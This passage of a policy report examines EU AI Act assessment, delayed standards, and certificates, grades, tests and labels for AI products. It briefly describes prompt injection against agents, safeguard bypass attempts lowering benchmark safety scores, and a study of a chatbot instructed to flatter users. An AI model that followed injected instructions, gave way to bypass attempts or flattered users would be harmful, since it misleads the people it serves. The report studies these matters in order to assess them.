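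If a biometric system for the police or immigration authorities would need assessment by a notified body, a public authority assesses it instead. A provider can decide that a system on the list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasons.

Most of the listed uses therefore need no outside assessment. An employer in New York City must have an independent auditor test its hiring software for bias, while a provider selling the same software in Europe can assess it itself before putting it on sale. The European duties cover much more than bias, and authorities can inspect the provider's documents later. Lawmakers wrote in the Act's preamble that certifiers should have a limited role at first because they had little experience with such risks. The Commission can later extend third-party assessment to more uses.

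When a notified body does assess a biometric system, it has stronger powers than TÜV Rheinland used at PIP. It examines the provider's quality system and the technical documents for the AI system. It can inspect the training and test data and ask for further tests. If the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can demand access to the model's internal parameters. It must audit the provider periodically, but the Act does not require surprise visits.

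A certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for AI in products. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned the change in advance and the original assessment covered it. The rules for modified aircraft are similar, and both sets of rules leave the problem of deciding which changes are substantial.

Member states have been able to designate notified bodies for AI since August 2025. Each designation covers particular types of system and appears in the Commission's public database, NANDO, so a buyer can check whether the body that issued a certificate is designated to assess that type of product. Experience with medical devices suggests that too few bodies may be ready in time.

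Makers of medical devices have tried to avoid having to follow two sets of rules. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would have stopped the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the member states instead agreed in May 2026 to keep devices fully within the Act. The dispute continues in the separate reform of the device rules, where TÜV-Verband still warned of exemptions in December.

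### The late standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards providers need were not ready. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. The two organisations missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025.

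Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, attributes the delay to a complex subject, limited resources, a tight timetable and the need for agreement within JTC 21, an unusually large and diverse committee. The committee also had to write some requirements from scratch, because existing international work did not cover them. In a separate article, Smith describes heated disputes among the hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part.

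A draft standard normally goes through an "Enquiry", in which national members vote and comment, and then a final vote. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a standard with a positive Enquiry could skip the final vote, with any comments left for the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Companies would get standards sooner, but critics might have to wait for a revision to see a flaw fixed.

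The EU then postponed the rules themselves in amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that one aim was to give companies the standards before the requirements apply. These are the main dates now in force.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies and general-purpose models |
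| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans added by the amendments |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The delay saves companies from guessing what the law requires, but job and loan applicants must wait 16 months longer for its protection.

By October 2026 the Official Journal had cited one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, on quality management. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that the standard turns the Act's article on quality management into procedures that companies can follow and auditors can check. A company that follows EN 18286 is presumed to comply with that article only, and a certificate for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 does not bring even that presumption. Meeting either standard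 does not show that a particular face-recognition system is accurate, just as approval of PIP's quality system did not show what was in its implants.

If the remaining standards are late again, all providers of biometric systems will need a notified body to do the assessment and will not be able to choose to do it themselves.

### General-purpose models

The models behind chatbots follow a different route, which involves no notified body and no CE mark for the model itself. The Act's strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. They can use the Code of Practice to show how they do this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission has endorsed the code, but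 the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write one for these models.

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must assess four risks before releasing a model: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As part of this, they must evaluate the model themselves and, with two exceptions, have qualified independent outsiders evaluate it too.

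The first applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed for the same risk. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, except by a negligible margin, and the company must know of no difference likely to increase the risk. This avoids repeating work for minor updates but relies on the company's judgement. METR refused to make a similar inference when it reviewed Claude Opus 4.6.

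The second exception applies if the company looks early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few evaluators are available, companies could often use this exception honestly. But a company could also fail to find an evaluator because it offered unattractive terms, so the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, would need to see those terms. A company that uses no outside evaluator must justify this in its report to the office.

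Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to check models without relying on the code. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. The Commission can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus expanded the office's enforcement role. The British and American government testers have no comparable legal right of access to models. The office still needs staff who can use these powers well, and an evaluation that begins after release may come too late to prevent some harms.

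### Who should write the standards?

Supporters of standards bodies value their technical knowledge, because parliaments cannot write test methods for every product and the engineers who build AI systems know which methods work. Standards are also easier to revise than laws. If Europe adopts or influences an international standard, a company can design one product for many countries, and European rules can spread to places where EU law does not apply.

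Agreement on standards is slow, and industry has a large role in it. Experts give their time, and big companies can more easily afford to send people to years of meetings. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant met Commission officials that month to discuss the range of experts on the committee and the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC. Company experts have an interest in rules that their employers can meet cheaply, though their high share of the membership does not prove that they wrote weak standards.

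A harder objection is that some technical choices are also moral ones. Suppose a tool looks for benefit fraud in two groups of 1,000 people, with 100 fraudsters in the first group and 20 in the second. In both groups it catches 80 per cent of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest people. It flags 170 people in the first group, of whom 47 per cent are fraudsters, and 114 in the second, of whom 14 per cent are. The tool would meet a standard that defines fairness as equal error rates, but not one that defines it as equally reliable flags. Unless the tool became perfect, making the flags equally reliable would mean accepting different error rates.

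More engineering knowledge cannot settle which of these is fairer, and neither does the Act. It requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable", without specifying how much risk is acceptable. If a standard fills these gaps, the private committee that writes it makes decisions that voters might expect elected politicians to make.

The Commission has some control, because it checks each standard against the Act before citing it and can write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. EU courts can also interpret harmonised standards, which they have treated as part of EU law since 2016. But judges and officials who review a finished standard may lack the expertise to question its details.

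To bring more people into standards work, the EU helps fund organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that one of them, the consumer group ANEC, worked on the quality management standard from the beginning. These organisations can comment and propose text, but they also have to persuade the national delegations, because only national standards bodies can vote.

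Finished standards have also been hard to access, because standards bodies earn money by selling copies. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had to release four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety, to two non-profit groups, because people must be able to read the law that affects them.

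## Certificates and safety ratings for buyers of AI

Most buyers of AI will never read a technical standard, even a free one, and are more likely to rely on a certificate, grade or seal. By late 2026 several organisations offered these for AI, mainly for business buyers. Parents choosing a chatbot for a child have much less to guide them.

### What buyers can see and how easily they can switch

A company choosing a supplier can usually find out the most. It can ask for confidential audit reports, try the product on its own data and write conditions into the contract. A bank that tries a customer service agent for a month can count how often the agent quotes the wrong fee, but a short trial will miss most rare faults. Switching suppliers may take days if the bank's software only sends text to a model and reads the reply, or months if the bank has built its procedures around one supplier's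 tools.

A public body can set conditions before anyone bids. It usually has to treat bidders equally and defend its choice, so it needs criteria it can write into a tender, such as a recognised certificate. It cannot switch suppliers quickly, because contracts often run for years and a replacement may require a new tender. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to guard against depending on a single AI supplier. A public body needs evidence about value for money and about harm to the people most affected, who may have no alternative. Someone applying for welfare benefits, for example, cannot go to another agency with better software.

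An individual sees only their own conversations with a chatbot. They can switch to another in minutes, often for free, although they may lose the history that the old one used to personalise answers. A parent sees even less, because the conversations are the child's. Some AI features are hard to avoid. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, found that parents and schools could not turn off the AI answers in Google Search.

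### Certificates for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers a company's management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records it uses to run its AI work. The company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It must also justify leaving out any of the 38 controls listed in an annex to the standard.

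The company chooses and pays a certifier, which normally audits it every year and issues a certificate valid for three years. ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for this work in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that ANAB accredited the following May. Buyers can usually see the certificate and a description of its scope, but not the auditor's detailed findings.

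In January 2025, Anthropic received a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A business customer can take this as evidence that the company had procedures for managing AI risks and that an outsider had checked them. The standard does not set a maximum rate of harmful answers, so two certified developers could sell chatbots that behave very differently. A certificate may also cover only part of a company, so a buyer should check that its scope includes the product they are considering.

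### AIUC-1 and the accountants

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched a certificate for them in 2025. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls. They cover risks that older certificates leave out, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page for the agent to follow.

The vendor decides which agent to submit and chooses an auditor, who collects evidence about the vendor's procedures. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited, says the tests include thousands of attacks based on real incidents. The process takes about four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which has a certified customer service agent. The certificate lasts 12 months, but the vendor must have the agent retested at least every three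 months to keep it.

Quarterly testing is much more frequent than a yearly audit, but an agent can change even more often. If a vendor replaces the underlying model every month, two versions will go untested between one test and the next.

In October 2026 AIUC and the American accountants' body AICPA launched a joint offering, which Desai describes as AIUC-1 combined with a SOC 2 examination. In that examination, an accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Many business customers already ask for these reports. The partners call their product the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2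 Trust Services Criteria*).

AIUC-1 certification is only partly independent. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The vendor also picks the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which gave inflated ratings to companies that paid them.

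AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if the agents it certified caused insured losses. This gives AIUC a reason to be strict that most certifiers lack, but the strength of that reason depends on how much of the loss AIUC itself would bear.

Some well-known companies hold AIUC-1 certificates. KPMG was the first of the four largest accounting firms to have an AI system certified, and it says other holders include Harvey, Cursor and Lovable. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lets certified companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry. But as with TRUSTe's privacy seal, a list of certified companies does not show how strict the test is.

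Zeltser still considers the report useful to a corporate buyer. He advises checking which agent, tools, model version and data the audit covered, and asking for the latest quarterly test results. He also advises close reading of the sections on safety and effects on society, where a vendor can meet some requirements with documents alone. A company with a security team can make these checks, but a small business that sees only the mark probably cannot.

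### Grades for AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers without requiring an application. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators.

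| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Current harms" includes benchmark results, privacy, safety incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

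The overall ranking can mislead someone choosing a product. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but both did better than Meta on current harms. The current-harms grade also covers matters such as military contracts, which have little to do with how a company's chatbot answers a medical question. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

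Small differences in the grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, missing a C+ by 0.02 points. The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within each area, and not every expert grades every area. It also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how closely the experts agreed.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. Its choice of indicators also reflects its own views. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These indicators probably have little effect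 on the overall score, but a buyer who disagrees with the institute's politics could reasonably ignore them.

For a large customer, the index is most useful as a source of questions. For example, the experts said that OpenAI's leaders should not be able to override its internal safety advisers. A government negotiating a contract with OpenAI could ask whether they still can.

### Tests of the chatbots themselves

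AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how a model responds to dangerous or inappropriate requests. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and bad specialist advice. MLCommons published 12,000 practice prompts and kept another 12,000 secret. A group of AI models judges the responses. The consortium's members, who include AI developers, fund its work.

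A model gets one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent", mostly by comparison with a reference system built from smaller open models. "Good" means the model gave between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable responses as the reference system. "Very good" means it gave fewer than half as many. Only "excellent" has a fixed limit. It requires fewer than one unacceptable response in 1,000, or at most 11 on 12,000 prompts.

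In its first grades, published in December 2024, MLCommons rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet "very good", GPT-4o "good" and a large Mistral model "fair". No model was rated "excellent". Developers have since replaced those models several times. The test prompts were single messages, so the grades do not show how a model behaves in a long conversation with someone who is becoming more distressed. Determined users can also get unsafe answers more often than the original results suggest. In an early version of a follow-up test in October 2025, attempts to get around the safeguards lowered the safety scores of 39 text models by about 20 percentage points on average.

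Common Sense Media tests finished products, which is closer to what parents need. Human experts at its Youth AI Safety Institute pose as young users and hold long conversations with a chatbot. The institute plans to automate some of the tests. Common Sense Media compares its reviews to nutrition labels.

On 7 October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. OpenAI had announced a teen version in August, and the institute had tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after its launch. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as advertised. But when testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, the parent received no alert.

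OpenAI said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). A parent has no practical way to tell who is right. But even if the alerts work better on older accounts, a parent who has just set up an account has the kind the testers used. Common Sense Media had no obvious reason to be hostile to OpenAI, since the two announced a partnership in 2024 and jointly backed a proposed California law on children and AI in January 2026.

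The rating had been "high risk" a year earlier, when Common Sense Media (2025) tested a version based on GPT-5. A parent who knew only that rating would have missed the downgrade. Ratings can also differ by use. In November 2025, in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media rated several chatbots "unacceptable" for teenagers' mental health support, including some it had rated more favourably for general use.

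| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | How often | Who pays | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | Accredited certifier | Yearly audits; three-year certificate | The company | Certificate and scope |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent and the controls around it | AIUC and an auditor it accredits | Tests every three months; yearly audit | The vendor | Mark and, for some holders, a registry entry |
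| AI Safety Index | A developer's conduct | Seven outside experts | About twice a year | The Future of Life Institute | Grades and evidence |
| Common Sense Media | A product or use, for children | Its own experts | No fixed schedule | Common Sense Media | Rating and full assessment |
| AILuminate | A model's response to harmful requests | MLCommons, with AI judges | No fixed schedule | Members of the consortium | Grades, methods and practice prompts |

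Nobody has checked these schemes against real injuries, as researchers did with Euro NCAP's star ratings for cars, so it is unclear whether people who use a better-graded chatbot come to less harm.

### Could insurers make AI safer?

Supporters of AI insurance often cite the origin of Underwriters Laboratories. Insurers worried about fires from the electrical displays at Chicago's world's fair in 1893, and an electrical engineer named William Merrill went to inspect the wiring. He persuaded insurers to pay for a small testing laboratory, which opened in 1894. The national association of fire insurers later backed it, and it became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901. Insurers also helped write a national electrical code in 1897, which gave inspectors rules to apply.

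Fire insurers had good reasons to pay for this. Their policies usually covered fire damage to a building whatever the cause, so they were already losing money to bad wiring. Fires were frequent enough to show which practices were dangerous. The insurers also acted together, so a strict insurer was less likely to lose customers to a lenient one.

Insurers are in a weaker position with AI than with fire. Some exclude AI from their policies, and the few records of past losses may be of little use in predicting losses from a new model. Fires in separate buildings mostly happen independently, but if thousands of companies build products on the same model, one fault could lead to claims from all of them at once.

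Insurers also ignore losses above a policy's limit. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 million of damage, and the policy pays at most $10 million. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10,000. It would therefore spend at most $10,000 a year on preventing the accident, even though society would gain from spending up to $500,000. AIUC's incentive to be strict would be weaker still if it passed most of the risk to other insurers.

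Insurance could work well for small, frequent losses that are easy to price, such as refunds that a shop's AI agent promises but the shop does not owe. An insurer could collect claims data from many shops, find out which safeguards reduced claims and charge less to shops that used them, much as the fire insurers did. Insurance would help much less with a rare catastrophe, or with harm to a teenager from a chatbot whose maker was not insured for that kind of claim.

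### Experiments on AI labels

An accurate label is useful only if people respond to it, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. In the survey, a certification label increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. The interviewees thought labels could ease concerns about privacy more readily than doubts about how well a system worked.

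Wischnewski and colleagues (2024), by contrast, found that a seal promising mathematical proof did not make people trust the system more, even though participants considered such a seal more important than seals for transparency or training data. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) mention one possible reason in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*: a label may help a product that people distrust but add little once they already trust it enough.

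Tausch and colleagues also tested whether labels affect what people say they would do with their money. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much an adviser should invest for them. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four advisers: software with no label, software certified by the German testing organisation TÜV, software with a mathematical proof that it followed the client's preferences, or a certified human.

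| Software adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

The paper's title asks whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior", because the median investment was €15,000 higher with the verified adviser than with the unlabelled one. But the differences in investment were not statistically significant, and chance alone would produce differences at least this large more than half the time. The study therefore does not show that the label affected trust or investment. Participants were also investing imaginary money, and people may pay more attention to a certificate when they could lose their own savings.

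The labels may also have failed to increase trust because the description of the certified adviser stated that certification did not ensure that the software worked correctly. People who did not trust the adviser more after reading this may have understood it correctly. The labels did make people feel that they understood the adviser better, particularly when it had been verified, although they had learned little about how it worked.

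The investment's reported result affected trust far more. At the end of the study, the researchers told half the participants that their investment had gained 10 per cent a year and the other half that it had lost 3 per cent. Trust was much higher among those told they had made money, even though the researchers named market conditions as one reason for the result. If people judge real products the same way, a few good experiences could easily outweigh a bad safety rating.

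Warnings have similar limits. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, taking the user's side whatever they had done. Some participants saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also warned that this could harm relationships and well-being.

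The basic banner had no measurable effect. The two stronger ones reduced people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small change, and made them slightly less likely to want to use it again. But neither had a clear effect on how strongly people believed they were in the right, or on their willingness to apologise or repair the relationship.

The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The strongest warning reduced people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 by which it reduced their view of the chatbot as objective. The smaller effect could be due to chance, but it could also be real. The strongest warning had almost no effect on people's willingness to repair the relationship. Even if the smaller effect is real, a warning did little to protect people from a chatbot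 that kept flattering them, and changing the chatbot would probably have helped more.

### Helping people trust the right product

A label can increase people's trust in AI without helping them tell reliable products from unreliable ones. Suppose 100 people use a reliable chatbot, 100 use an unreliable one, and 50 in each group follow the advice they get. If a seal on both products raises that number to 65 in each group, 15 more people are following the unreliable chatbot's advice. A useful label might instead raise the number to 65 for the reliable chatbot and lower it to 35 for the unreliable one, which would leave average trust unchanged.

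An experiment on labels should therefore include products known to be better and worse, and measure whether the label widens the gap in trust between them. The robo-adviser study could not do this because its software was imaginary. In the warning study, every participant used the same flawed chatbot, so lower trust was an improvement, but the study could not show whether the banner would also have reduced trust in a good one. This limitation matters because a basic warning that appears on every chatbot gives nobody a reason to choose one over another.

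Professional buyers may respond differently from the public. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed sample labels modelled on the EU's energy labels to 16 people, most of whom worked with AI. Most liked the labels, and one compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine. Participants disagreed about whether companies should be allowed to certify themselves. The interviews are useful for designing a label, but they do not show that a label would help anyone make better choices.

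### Security labels for connected devices

Labels for internet-connected devices, such as cameras and smart door locks, are probably the closest working model for labelling AI. Like AI products, these devices can change through software updates, and their owners cannot easily see how secure they are.

Singapore introduced a four-level security label for devices in October 2020. At the first level, the maker declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as having no shared default password and receiving security updates. The second level adds requirements for how the maker designs and maintains the device. At the third, a laboratory also examines the software for known weaknesses, and at the fourth, its testers try to break in. A label is valid while the maker provides security updates, for up to three years.

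Several hundred products have received the label. Singapore helped it spread by making the first level compulsory for home Wi-Fi routers in 2021, and by agreeing with Finland, Germany and South Korea to recognise one another's labels. The number of labelled products is therefore a poor measure of how many shoppers look for the label. But the levels have clear meanings, so a buyer can tell a maker's own declaration from a laboratory's test.

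Even a well-designed label can stall, as the voluntary US Cyber Trust Mark did. The Federal Communications Commission approved it in March 2024. Each certified device would carry a shield and a code that buyers could scan to find out how long the maker would provide updates. The commission chose UL Solutions to lead the scheme, then began investigating the company's links with China in 2025. UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025, before any product on sale carried the mark.

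Government purchasing was supposed to create demand for the mark. A June 2025 executive order called for rules requiring federal suppliers of such devices to use it by January 2027. A rule like this can persuade manufacturers to apply, but only if somebody is running the scheme and laboratories are ready to test their products.

A security label can rely partly on a checklist of features, such as having no default password. An AI label would also have to include test results, because a checklist of features wouldn't show whether a chatbot responds well to a frightened teenager.

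### A sample label for a chatbot

The table shows what a label for an imaginary consumer product, ExampleChat, might contain, using invented results. The ranges show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured rate.

| Field | Sample entry | Could somebody fill it in today? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Free app, adult accounts, text conversations in English | Yes |
| Version | The model and safeguards in use on 2 November 2026 | Only with the developer's help |
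| Test dates | 2–13 November 2026, using ordinary accounts | Yes |
| Suicide and self-harm | Unsafe replies in 18 of 1,000 conversations (1.1–2.8%) | Partly; there is no agreed definition of "unsafe" |
| Urgent medical symptoms | Advice to wait in 6 of 500 cases (0.6–2.6%) | Partly; doctors would have to agree on the cases |
| Attempts to bypass safeguards | 12 of 50 methods worked | Partly; the result depends on the testers' skill |
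| Harm to real users | Not known | No |
| Auditor | Name, accreditation and source of payment | Name and payment, but not accreditation for this work |
| Expiry | 2 February 2027, or sooner if the model or safeguards change | Only if the developer reports changes |
| Full report | Link to methods, results and exclusions | Yes, apart from secret test questions |

The label has no overall grade, because a parent worried about self-harm and an adult with a heart condition need different information. Leaving out a grade also avoids the problem Los Angeles had with restaurants just above and below the cut-off for an A. But the label's ten lines may be too many for someone installing a free app, so an app store might show only the expiry date and the results for the harms the user selects. Fischer and colleagues similarly suggest interactive labels that show different amounts of detail to different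 readers.

Buyers would also need help comparing products. If a rival gave 25 unsafe replies in 1,000 conversations, ExampleChat's 18 would look better, but the gap could easily be due to chance. The label could then read "no clear difference". Testers would also have to use the same kinds of conversation for every product.

The version field would be the hardest to keep accurate, because outside testers often cannot tell when a developer has changed the model behind an app. A contract or a law would have to require developers to report such changes. Testers could also repeat a small, secret set of conversations every week and suspend the label if the answers became clearly worse.

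A short expiry would make testing expensive. Human experts cannot easily repeat thousands of prompts for every product every three months. Automated tests could cover simple requests at low cost, so experts could concentrate on long conversations with users in crisis, where the Youth AI Safety Institute found some of ChatGPT's most serious failures.
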